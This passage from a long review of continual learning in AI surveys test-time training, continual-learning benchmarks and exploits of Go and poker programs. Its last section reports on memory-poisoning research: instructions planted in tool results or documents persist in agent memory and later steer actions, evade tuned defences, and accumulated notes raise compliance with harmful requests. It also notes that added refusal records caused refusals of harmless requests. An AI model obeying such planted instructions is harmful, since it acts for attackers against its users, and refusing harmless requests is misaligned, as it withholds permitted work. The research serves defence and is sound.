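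Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general and consider it a natural consequence of limited capacity. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, likewise told IBM Think that the results don't resolve forgetting, though updating at several speeds might reduce it.

### Adding a sleep phase

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers and two new co-authors, argues that Hope's updates only postpone forgetting. New knowledge moves to slower blocks without being condensed, so it takes up just as much of the model's capacity. Hope also strengthens mainly what it happens to recall, and it updates from the current context alone, without working out how new knowledge relates to old.

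Their remedy is to alternate between using the model and letting it "sleep". In the first stage of sleep, the model unlocks some unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned. The older weights in the slow block stay as they are, so the new knowledge doesn't overwrite them. In the second stage, which they call dreaming, the model writes its own practice material and trains on it by reinforcement learning. (Anthropic's "dreaming" is a different process that revises written notes and changes no weights.)

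The sleep stage helped in tests of learning facts, learning from a few examples, handling long inputs and learning tasks in sequence. This is the most complete proposal of its kind so far, since it covers both the fast change and the transfer into lasting weights. But a model that unlocks new weights every time it sleeps must either keep growing or eventually run out of them, and a system that used this method for years would reach that point. Dreaming, like other self-generated replay, can also reinforce the model's own mistakes.

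### Adding fast weights to an existing model

Titans and the full version of Hope need training from scratch, which is expensive. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, use part of an existing model as the fast memory instead, namely the last matrix in its feedforward blocks. The model reads a chunk of text, typically 512 or 1,024 tokens, with the current matrix and then updates it:

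$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\hat V^{\top} Z$$

The rows of $Z$ are the keys and the rows of $\hat V$ are the values. The values include information about the tokens that come next, so the memory stores what is useful for prediction, whereas earlier layers learn to reproduce the current token.

Updates under this rule don't depend on what the memory already returns. In the one-number example, each update with the value 2 adds 0.5, so $W$ goes to 0.5 and then 1, and with enough repetition it would pass 2 and keep growing. If two updates with the value $-2$ follow the first two, they bring $W$ back to 0. The new pair cancels the old one instead of replacing it, and the memory returns neither value. The rule has no forgetting term either, but the model resets the matrix to its original weights at the end of each document so that one document can't affect the next. The reset is sensible for a tool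 that reads documents, but it prevents the method as published from learning anything lasting.

Feng and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without the method. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the method raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 41.7% to 43.9% at 256,000. At 4,000 tokens it lowered the score by half a point. Models with 8 and 14 billion weights gained 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64,000 tokens. The gains are small but fairly convincing, because both versions had the same training. However, in the comparison of eight methods on Qwen3-8B, the method helped the model little in learning new tasks.

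Other researchers have since changed the details. *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates selective, and *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) changes what the memory learns to produce. Both methods are still meant to use a long input better.

### Whether the fast weights store anything useful

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tried the simplest version, taking plain gradient steps on the text in models that had not been prepared for this. Models with ordinary attention got 5–8% better at predicting the rest of a document. One of them predicted books better with a 2,000-token context than the same model did when frozen with a 32,000-token context.

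But the updates didn't help the models answer questions. Across eight benchmarks, cutting the input to a short window lowered the frozen models' scores by 6 to 50 points, and updating the weights on the whole document first recovered none of the loss. The updates captured the document's style and vocabulary but not its facts. Saka's results show that running gradient descent on the input isn't enough, so the benefit has to come from training the slow weights in advance to use the updates. Titans and in-place training do this, so the results don't refute them.

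Hybrid models in the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 series gained less than 1%. Three of every four blocks in these models already contain a small matrix that the model rewrites at every token, using almost the same rule as the one-number example, so another gradient step added little. Models that people can download today therefore already have a form of fast weights, but they are still not lifelong learners.

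Saka also tried to store particular facts by training models on sentences that stated them. The models recalled 30% of the facts, compared with 80% when the facts were in the input, and lost 36 to 38 points on a mathematics test. Saka got much better results by putting a conclusion in the model's input, recording the model's judgements, and training it to make the same judgements without the conclusion, much as SDFT does. On 100 small rule-guessing games, the trained model did about as well as a model with the conclusion in its input, and its mathematics score did not fall.

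A more basic criticism is that these layers may not work as memories. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) reports that taking more gradient steps on each input makes a trained layer fit the keys and values better but steadily worsens the model's results, both in language models and in generating new views of a scene. If the layer only stored pairs and looked them up, better storage should help, or at least do no harm. One possible reason for the decline is that the slow weights have learned to work with a memory trained for a fixed number of steps. Letting such a layer learn for longer doesn't automatically improve it, which is a poor sign for a system meant to learn for years.

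### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text or finds facts in a long input. A lifelong learner also has to carry changes into later sessions, improve at a skill and keep the improvement for months.

The amount of text a model can handle isn't the main gap. After fine-tuning, Hope could still answer questions about facts scattered through 10 million tokens, while Titans got rapidly worse beyond one million. At the reading speed Amodei assumes, a person would need weeks or more to read 10 million tokens. But finding a fact in a very long text is different from getting better at a job.

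Developers could make the changes last by not resetting the fast weights, but later sessions would then overwrite earlier ones. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) tests this kind of persistence on multi-session conversations. Its system, CLAM, updates a small set of weights without gradient steps and keeps a buffer of past episodes. On the longer of two benchmarks, CLAM's weights alone gave about 15% accuracy, while a fine-tuning baseline fell to between 5% and 8%. In a separate test with histories of increasing length, test-time training never reached 5%. So far, weights can carry only a little information from one session to the next. The complete system led every other weight-based memory by at least 28 points on the longer benchmark, so most of its accuracy there probably comes from the buffer.

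Skill is harder still, because the slow weights control how far a correction spreads. In a simple matrix memory with keys of length 1, a correction stored under key $k_1$ changes the output for another key $k_2$ by $k_1\cdot k_2$ times as much as it changes the output for $k_1$. Suppose a Go program had such a memory and lost a ring. If its slow weights gave the next kind of ring a key at right angles to the first, the correction wouldn't affect how the program judged that ring. If they gave ordinary safe groups almost the same key as the lost ring, the correction would make the program misjudge safe groups. The second problem is quite likely, since the program lost the ring by mistaking it for a safe group. Fast weights can't fix this unless the slow weights already give the lost ring and safe groups sufficiently different keys.

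### How the architectures compare

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) compares repeated summaries with overnight fine-tuning on the day's conversations, over ten long programming sessions. Three rounds of summarising preserved 36.8% of the knowledge, while fine-tuning preserved 80.4%. This result favours retraining, although a full searchable record would be a stronger baseline than a summary. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes writing facts one after another into models with 4 and 8 billion weights. With every training method tested, varied examples of a fact helped the models answer new questions about it more than repeating one statement did.

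The table scores each architecture on the requirements for lifelong learning. "Partly" means the architecture met the requirement in narrow tests or with clear losses, and "untested" means the experiments described so far don't measure that requirement. The test-time-training column covers the original layers, Titans and in-place training.

| Requirement | Frozen transformer | Transformer with external memory | Regularly retrained transformer | Test-time-training designs | Hope |
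|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes last beyond the session | No | Yes | Yes | No, in the standard designs | Untested |
| Keeps earlier abilities | Yes | Partly; revised notes can do harm | Partly | Yes, because of the reset | Partly; short series of tasks only |
| Can still learn after long use | No lasting learning | Partly; gains often fade | Untested over years | Untested | Untested |
| Learns from few examples | Within one input | Partly | Partly | Partly, within one input | Partly, within one input |
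| Applies a lesson to related cases | Within one input | Partly | Partly; mostly facts | Untested for skills | Untested for skills |
| Replaces outdated knowledge | Within one input | Partly | Partly | Untested beyond one input | Untested |
| Copes without being told the task | Yes, but without lasting learning | Partly; must find the right note | Partly; people usually choose the data | Yes, by design | Yes, by design; untested in long use |

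## How well current systems learn from experience, as measured

Several tests published in 2026 measure how much AI systems improve with experience. Frozen models that keep a record of their past work improve, but usually by much less than they could. In the test that measures this most directly, the best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. The typical system in that test learned almost nothing about poker opponents that played by fixed rules.

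### Separating learning from ability

An ordinary score can't show learning, because it combines what a system could already do with what it learned during the test. A system that scores 90% on both the first and last tasks may have learned nothing. Rising scores don't prove learning either, since the later tasks may be easier.

The remedy is to run the same system on the same tasks twice. In one run it keeps its experience from task to task, and in the other the researchers reset it before each task. The difference between the two average scores is the system's gain. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide the gain by the room for improvement, so that they can compare systems that start at different levels:

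$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0. Its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. A system that goes from 0.80 to 0.82 has a higher score but a normalised gain of only 10%.

Sometimes no learner can reach the maximum score. In the benchmark's database test, for example, scoring 100% would require answering every question, including the first, without looking anything up. Even a perfect learner would therefore score below 100%, and nobody knows by how much.

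### Six kinds of work

Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, contains 301 tasks in six series. The system being tested fixes bugs in two software libraries, uses 90 scans to map which radio channels are in use, estimates survival rates for a fictional disease, answers questions about a database, plays poker and forecasts furniture sales. Each series has a hidden structure that the system can discover only from experience. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

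In the database test, for example, the system answers 40 questions about product reviews and may run up to 15 queries before each answer. Column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A system that remembers these facts needs fewer queries later. After question 20, one table gets a new name, and a new price column appears next to the old one, which is now out of date. The system then has to detect that some of what it learned is no longer true.

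The table gives the normalised gains for the two models that the researchers tested with several kinds of memory. "Plain history" means the model's input contains everything that has happened so far. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook, and the notepad holds notes that the model keeps updating. Claude Code and Codex are programming agents that summarise their history when it gets long.

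| System | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| Plain history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% |

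Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly show this for ACE, which was also the most expensive system, at about $63 for a full run compared with $18 for plain history on the same model. The result is less clear for Mem0, which tied with plain history in the paper and is ahead of it on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so it doesn't yet cover the strongest current models. Its human baseline wasn't ready either.

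Results varied widely between kinds of work. Claude Code raised its average score on the database questions from 0.21 to 0.55, a normalised gain of 44%, and its normalised gain in sales forecasting was 65%. In the survival studies, no system worked out the hidden structure, although the experts had judged it learnable. Systems get no scores during that series, so they have to learn by comparing one study with another.

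Asawa and colleagues report that systems often keep early wrong beliefs even after feedback shows their answers are wrong. They don't say how often this happens, and their detailed examples show other ways of misusing evidence. In one sales run, the system treated its forecast for a bed frame in New York as too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. One round later it treated that as too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580. It had let the latest result outweigh all its information about the long-run trend. In a survival study, a system gave the same estimate for 28 of 36 patient groups because the current data didn't cover them, although it had seen earlier studies that covered the relevant variables.

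### Learning a poker opponent's habits

The poker series is the closest of the six to the Go case, because the system has to adapt to an opponent. It plays 120 hands against three simple programs. One calls every bet, one folds unless its cards are strong, and one bets aggressively with weak cards. The opponent changes after hands 20, 50, 60 and 95, and two of the programs return, so a system that remembers them should do better the second time.

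The researchers measure winnings in big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 gained the most from experience. It won 343 big blinds over the 120 hands, compared with about 285 when the researchers reset it before each hand. An expert strategy that knew each opponent's rules from the start would have won about 1,139, so the best normalised gain was only 7%.

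Five of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without it, and the median gain was about one big blind over the whole series. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad fell from 317 to 115. One possible reason is that a lesson about one opponent is wrong for the next. For example, bluffing works very well against a program that folds too often but fails against one that never folds.

These figures are noisy. The largest gain, 58.5 big blinds, has a standard error of 29, and the researchers measured each system's baseline score, without experience, only once. The ranking could easily change in a repeat, but the lack of any large gain is less likely to be due to chance.

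The test is also much easier than defending against a Go adversary. The three programs follow fixed rules and never respond to what the system does. The system only has to find a weakness in its opponent, whereas KataGo would have to find and correct one of its own.

### Comparisons with people

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people on 20 new text games whose rules the players had to discover. Some rules contradict common sense, such as in an office game where stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Each player got five attempts at a game, or ten at each of the five hardest. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, without AI tools or code.

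A score of 100 is the best possible result in most games and the estimated best in the others. The last column compares average scores in the later attempts with those in the earlier ones.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Later minus earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
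| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory between attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Average participant | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

The best human score, 84.3, is higher than any AI score, but the comparison favours people. The human figure uses the top participant's score for each game, so it combines the best results of many different people. Each AI figure averages the best attempts from three runs. The average participant scored 43.6, and only one of the AI systems did worse. The average participant also improved less than the leading systems. The results show that some people can still beat these systems at particular games, but they don't support the idea that people generally learn such games better.

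Li and colleagues also compared how the three best people in each game played with how Opus 5 played when run in six different ways. Successive attempts had a similarity of 0.54 for people and 0.66 for Opus 5, where 1 means repeating exactly the same actions. After a worse attempt, people set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 5. The difference in similarity fits the idea that AI systems explore too little. The recovery figures are weaker evidence, because the human one rests on only 39 setbacks and choosing people by their best scores favours those who recovered well.

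The test includes a control for learning. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, averaged 31.9 when it kept nothing between attempts and 48.0 when its input contained the full record of earlier attempts. That gain is 24% of the difference between 31.9 and 100, which is close to the best result in Continual Learning Bench, although the tasks are very different.

### Professional and research work

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, uses longer and more realistic assignments. Its 120 tasks come from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, a chip engineer lists the bugs in an old processor design, then diagnoses one, adapts the fixes, checks security and finally writes a notice for customers.

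The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. These scores are low partly because an agent that fails a level can't attempt the later levels in that task. Opus 5 passed 286 of the 378 levels it reached, or 76%. The marking is also strict, because an agent has to meet every requirement in a level, and a level has 27 on average. An agent with an independent 99% chance of meeting each requirement would pass a level of that size only 76% of the time.

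The researchers ran the exam twice. In the first run, agents had one attempt at each level. In the second, agents that failed were told which broad category of requirement they had missed and could try again. The median improvement was 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and software. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 13.2 points, and one system got worse.

This improvement isn't a gain in the sense defined above, because agents had both feedback and another attempt in the second run. The paper acknowledges that measuring what agents carry from task to task would require comparing them with agents reset before each task. The exam shows that agents often fail at long professional work, but not how much of that is a failure to learn.

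In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on series of related machine-learning problems, both with and without their files and history from earlier problems. The agents had 30 minutes for each problem. After a quarter of that time, their solutions scored 24 points higher with experience than without it, on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with substantially better solutions, by 7.6 points, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse with experience.

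Experience mostly gave the agents a quicker start. When Qin and colleagues measured only the improvement after each agent's first working solution, all five agents did worse with experience than without it. They had a better starting point but did not search any better from it. A head start is valuable to a Go program defending against a new exploit, because it has little time. But it wouldn't help much if the right defence was something the program had never tried.

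In a further experiment, agents wrote cards summarising their earlier experiments, and the researchers gave later agents the relevant cards, cards from an unrelated series or none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated cards improved the final results by similar amounts. Even a proper gain can therefore be misleading, because some of it may come from general advice about how to run experiments or from having more material to think about. AgentCL, which Qin and colleagues also cite, tests memory on series of coding, research and reasoning tasks and warns that keeping experience doesn't always help.

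### How much of the problem is memory

The strongest evidence that memory holds these systems back comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions, where the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a level's score is the ratio of the number of actions a good human player needs to the number the AI needs, squared and capped at 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% of the credit. When the test came out in March 2026, people had solved every game, but no leading model scored as much as 1%.

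Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 30.2% for Opus 5 in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when tested with software that lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in results released on December 4, with a special setup called a provider adapter.

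Part of the rise came from better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its reasoning from one action to the next and summarise old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score as 38.3% with these settings and 7.8% in the official test, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. That is almost a fivefold rise, more than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the official run may have differed in other ways too. The model's weights and its ability to reason about a puzzle were the same in both cases.

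The design of the memory also matters. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that agents with a dedicated memory system scored 50.2% on 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, while the same agents with ordinary text files scored 38.4%. Simple memory is therefore not always best, although text files of notes aren't the same as a full history. Changing the software around the model had an effect of similar size in Learn2Play Bench, where GPT-5.6 Sol's best-attempt score was 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in OpenAI's own Codex. Li and colleagues think this is partly because developers train their models to work with their own software, so not all of the difference is due to memory.

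ARC-AGI-3 is a limited test of lifelong learning because a player has to remember only what happens within one game, and because it also measures other abilities. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes converting five of the games to text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.37% on the original test, cleared every level of the text versions in 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The conversion changed some of the puzzles, but the result suggests that much of the early difficulty was in seeing the board. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also argues that perception matters more than planning in these games.

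The test's creators had drawn the opposite conclusion from an experiment with Opus 4.6, which scored 97.1% on a familiar game with handmade software and zero on an unfamiliar one. However, the software may have handled some of the visual perception for the model in the familiar game.

Developers may also have trained their newer models on similar puzzles. The Decoder noted in July that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, and that the model improved far less on a private set of puzzle games. Even so, frozen models are now clearly good at figuring out how a small, unfamiliar world works as they go.

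Poor memory can't fully explain the weak results elsewhere, because these systems often fail to use what they have stored. In Continual Learning Bench, the system with the full history had nearly everything it needed in its input and still gained only 25%. In the survival studies, the system had seen the evidence but did not apply it. Better storage does help, as supporters of written memory argue.

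### Wrong conclusions and too little exploration

A wrong belief can stop a system from trying the things that would show the belief is wrong. In one Learn2Play game, players combine ingredients to make gems. Opus 5, using a method that rewrites its instructions after each attempt, tried to combine jade with opal and got worthless slag. The new instructions prohibited combining gems of that kind or better, which ruled out many combinations it hadn't tried. It scored 46, then 81, then 83 three times in a row.

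Li and colleagues see this as a reason to keep complete records, as Zhang and colleagues' experiments with notes also suggested. Of the six methods they compared, plain history did best with Kimi K3, but the method that rewrites its instructions had the highest average score with Opus 5. A run of Opus 5 in OpenCode made almost the same mistake about gems, even though it could review its earlier results. After one failure, it wrote that it should never combine third-tier gems, then kept repeating a plan it already knew. A full record lets a system correct a belief only if something prompts it to check.

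Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with mystery stories in *AHABENCH*. An agent hears part of a story and asks up to 20 questions to work out the rest. In unsuccessful games, agents sometimes repeated a hypothesis that an earlier answer had ruled out, or stopped after finding one plausible twist. The agents could see the whole conversation, so their mistakes came from how they interpreted answers and chose the next question.

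Some failures come from poor planning rather than wrong beliefs or poor exploration. In a game about an inn, Opus 5 had learned which guests couldn't stay next to each other, but it gave each guest the first suitable room and had no safe room left for a later one.

Exploring too little hurts a system more against the Go adversary than in a puzzle, because the adversary chooses the situation. A system can still score points in a puzzle with a mediocre strategy, but if a Go program stops exploring once it has a wrong explanation for its loss, the adversary will use the same attack again.

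### Lessons that carry over

A system could remember everything and still need a separate lesson for each new case, as the Go programs did with rings. AhaBench tests how much a system learns from a single example. A model first works on a mathematical computation, then sees either only the correct answer or the answer with an explanation and working code. It then has to do the same computation on new inputs.

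Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems after seeing the explanation and code, but only 6% after seeing the answer alone. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%. Results with the explanation and code partly measure the ability to reuse someone else's program. The answer-only results are more relevant to exploits, because a system that loses a game also sees only the outcome. The best current models are newer and much stronger at mathematics, so they might work out the method from the answer alone more often.

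Experience with earlier mystery stories also helped little on new ones. After six solved stories, Qwen 3.6 Plus, the only one of five models with a clear gain, scored 37 out of 100 on a new story, up from 24 without that experience. It scored far higher, 86, at the start of the series, when the researchers also showed it a full set of good questions and answers about the current story.

Half of the Learn2Play games test generalisation more directly by keeping the rules the same from one attempt to the next but changing the characters, objects or layout. Li and colleagues compared how fast systems improved in these games and in versions where nothing changed. Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the game stayed the same and by 2.2 when it changed. Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5 points, respectively.

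The records of individual games suggest that this is because a better frozen model can generalise more from its lessons. In one game, the player serves dishes to a king and has to learn his tastes. GPT-5 Mini kept serving whichever dish was first on the menu, even after the menu had changed. Opus 5 worked out which combination of five features the king would accept and used that to find matching dishes on new menus.

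But the new menus follow the same rule as the old ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) sets a harder test by measuring whether practice on one set of puzzles saves effort on different ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro saved 37% of its effort on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it had already met and 13% on games it had already met from ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series. It saved nothing on new puzzles in either test. These initial results come from one model, but they closely resemble those of the Go experiments.

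### Short tests of frozen models

These tests give little evidence about whether changing the weights would help. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes them, and Li and colleagues deliberately excluded such methods. The Continual Learning Exam and Continual AutoResearch also kept the weights fixed. AhaBench's rules allow weight updates, but its first results come from frozen models. The earlier comparison of eight methods included weight updates, though only brief ones in a small model. The low gains therefore show the limits of current models with current memory software, but not whether another kind of learner would do better.

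The tests are also short. Continual AutoResearch has three to five problems in each series, and Learn2Play has at most ten attempts per game. The longest run in the Continual Learning Exam took 102 hours of working time, after which an employee would still be new. Some problems, such as loss of plasticity and notes that get worse with repeated revision, may appear only in longer runs.

A longer test might also show more learning. In Continual AutoResearch's artificial problem series, four of the five agents benefited more from experience on every later task than on the first. Nobody has run such a series long enough to find out whether the benefit keeps growing.

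## Whether a system that keeps learning is harder to exploit

A system that learned from its defeats would be harder to exploit in one way, because each attack would eventually stop working. But attackers would also supply some of the experience it learned from, so they could teach it something false. Experiments from 2026 show that language-model agents with written memory are often easy to mislead this way. Whether learning helps or hurts depends largely on whether the system can check a lesson before relying on it.

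### Practising against a target that never changes

Everything an attacker discovers about a frozen program stays true. The attacker can lose a million games while looking for a weakness, and the program will not become any harder to beat. Once an attack works, it keeps working in later games and against every copy.

An attacker would need much more compute per win against a system that learns from its losses. The original ring adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, or about 2.2 GPU-days per win if it beats a frozen KataGo a thousand times. If KataGo had stopped falling for the attack after five losses, each win would have taken about 445 GPU-days. Someone might use that much compute for one very valuable win, but not for each win in a long series.

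Continued learning protects a system less if attackers can practise on a copy. Anyone could train against a frozen copy of an open-source program, as Tseng and colleagues did, even if the version in use kept learning. Learning would then limit how long an attack worked, but it wouldn't stop anyone from finding one. The version in use might have changed enough since it was copied to defeat the attack, but the ring attack also won some games against programs that the adversary had never trained against. Learning protects a private system better, because attackers have to practise on the system itself and each attempt gives it a chance to learn.

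If a thousand copies of a program learn only from their own games, an attacker can beat each of them five times. A commenter in the 2023 thread *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* pointed out that human experts are better protected because they either remember losing to a strategy or hear about it from others. Copies of a program could share their lessons too, but a false lesson would then reach all of them.

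### A champion with no memory

The same thread contains a thought experiment about how much human players rely on memory, in which someone plays a Go champion many times and wipes the champion's memory after every game. One commenter thought the attacker might eventually find a trick that worked, even though people vary their moves. Another imagined a program that plays a professional, travels back in time and plays the same person again, millions of times, while a strong amateur studies the results. This commenter thought the amateur might find a type of position in which the professional always makes the same oversight, but wasn't sure.

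Professionals may rarely lose to tricks because they have few blind spots, or because they correct each one after a loss or two. Nobody can run an experiment to separate these explanations, so we don't know how much each contributes. Learning from past losses can't fully explain how people resist the ring attack, since even amateurs can stop it without having lost to it before.

Remembering an attack doesn't guarantee recovery either. Another commenter gave the example of people in abusive relationships, who may fail to adapt even after a partner has manipulated them many times.

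### What a learner would have to get right

A program would first have to notice that a loss was unusual. In ring attacks, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. If a 99% estimate were accurate, KataGo would still lose one such game in a hundred, so one loss is weak evidence of an exploit. Three such losses in a row against the same opponent would happen one time in a million. A simple check of KataGo's records could therefore have flagged the adversary within a few games.

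Finding the cause is harder, but the program could work backwards from the end of the game. Just before the capture, even a short search shows that the ring is lost. The program could then search from one move earlier each time, looking for the last position in which a different move would have won. This works only if the search reaches the capture, and in some of the positions that Wang and colleagues tested, even a billion visits weren't enough.

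The program would then have to draw a general lesson from a handful of games, which the Go programs failed to do. It would also have to avoid overgeneralizing. If it concluded that every ring was in danger, it would waste moves defending safe ones. An opponent could exploit this by building harmless rings and gaining a free move elsewhere each time the program defended one. Retraining therefore has to include safe rings as well as ones in danger.

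### A poker program that repaired itself overnight

The best example of a program that closed gaps in its strategy during a match is Libratus, which beat four professional poker players in January 2017. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) reports that it won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands over 120,000 hands and 20 days.

Before the match, Libratus had calculated a strategy for a simplified version of poker with a limited list of bet sizes. If an opponent bet an unlisted amount early in a hand, Libratus treated it as the nearest listed one. This caused small errors that a good player could look for. According to TribLive's *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, the professionals spent hours each night searching the day's hands for weaknesses.

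Overnight, Libratus identified the opening-round bet sizes that the professionals had used most and that were furthest from the sizes on its list. It calculated responses to several of them, and by morning it added those whose calculations had settled. The rest of its strategy stayed the same, so the additions were unlikely to damage it.

Libratus used the professionals' bets to decide where to look for gaps but filled them using game theory, so the repairs worked against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm mostly avoided the more common method of learning an opponent's mistakes and exploiting them, because learning this way makes a player exploitable too. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors player always chooses the best reply to its opponent's past moves, an opponent who knows this can predict each move and win every round.

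Libratus had an advantage over KataGo because its designers knew what kind of gap it had, and the program could measure each gap by comparing a bet with its list. There is no such list of the positions KataGo misjudges. The match is also weak evidence of how much the repairs helped, because the professionals never played a version without them. They did notice the improvement, and one of them, Jimmy Chou, told Carnegie Mellon that the most surprising thing was the program's ability to "learn every day and get better", GeekWire reports.

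### Teaching the wrong lesson

Go and poker give a learner some protection against false lessons. An opponent can lose on purpose to make a bad move look good, but the program can test the move by calculation. An agent doing office work often can't test what it learns this way. If it reads in a document that the user wants invoices copied to a certain address, it can't calculate whether that is true.

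*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested how long one piece of bad information can affect an agent. The researchers gave agents series of ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging. During one task, a tool's result contained a planted instruction. The researchers then checked whether the agent followed the instruction in later sessions, when the instruction could reach it only through its memory. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, over 93 series of tasks. For the last column, the researchers tuned the planted text to each memory system.

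| Memory system | Stored the instruction | Retrieved it, share of later sessions | Followed it later, share of series | Followed it later, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |

The systems that retrieved the instruction most often were also the most affected by it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. This is a serious problem for fast learners, because the sensitivity to a single experience that helps a system recover from one defeat also makes it easier for an attacker to mislead it with one document.

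Agents follow the instruction less often when their memory already holds a long history. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed the four kinds of work, agents followed the instruction in at most 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But a long history could also make an agent less likely to apply a correct lesson from a single defeat.

False memories about a user can be even more effective. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents to make assistants store invented facts or preferences. When the aim was to change how the assistant talked or what it believed, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64%. When the aim was to change what an agent did, Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 6.5%. Once a false memory was in the model's input during a related task, the six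 models tested took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, compared with 6% to 17% on unrelated tasks.

Defences against these attacks can fail much as the repairs to KataGo did. For Kimi K2.6, carefully tuned instructions not to store memories from outside documents cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% when the researchers let the attack adapt to those instructions. The same instructions held up completely for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a defence may work for some models and not others.

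Experience can also make agents less safe without an attacker. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up notes from harmless web tasks, then gave them harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the requests before it had any notes and 51% afterwards. Extra instructions of the same length as the notes raised the figure only to 38%, so the longer input wasn't the cause. The notes described how to complete tasks but almost never when to refuse, which made the agents more inclined to act. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm but also led the agents to refuse some harmless requests.

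These experiments changed only written memory, not the weights, so they don't show how easily an attacker could poison a model through weight updates. A single user would find it hard to poison a model that learns from very many users at once, as Cursor's does, for the same reason that one user's correction barely changes it.

### Cheating that spread between agents

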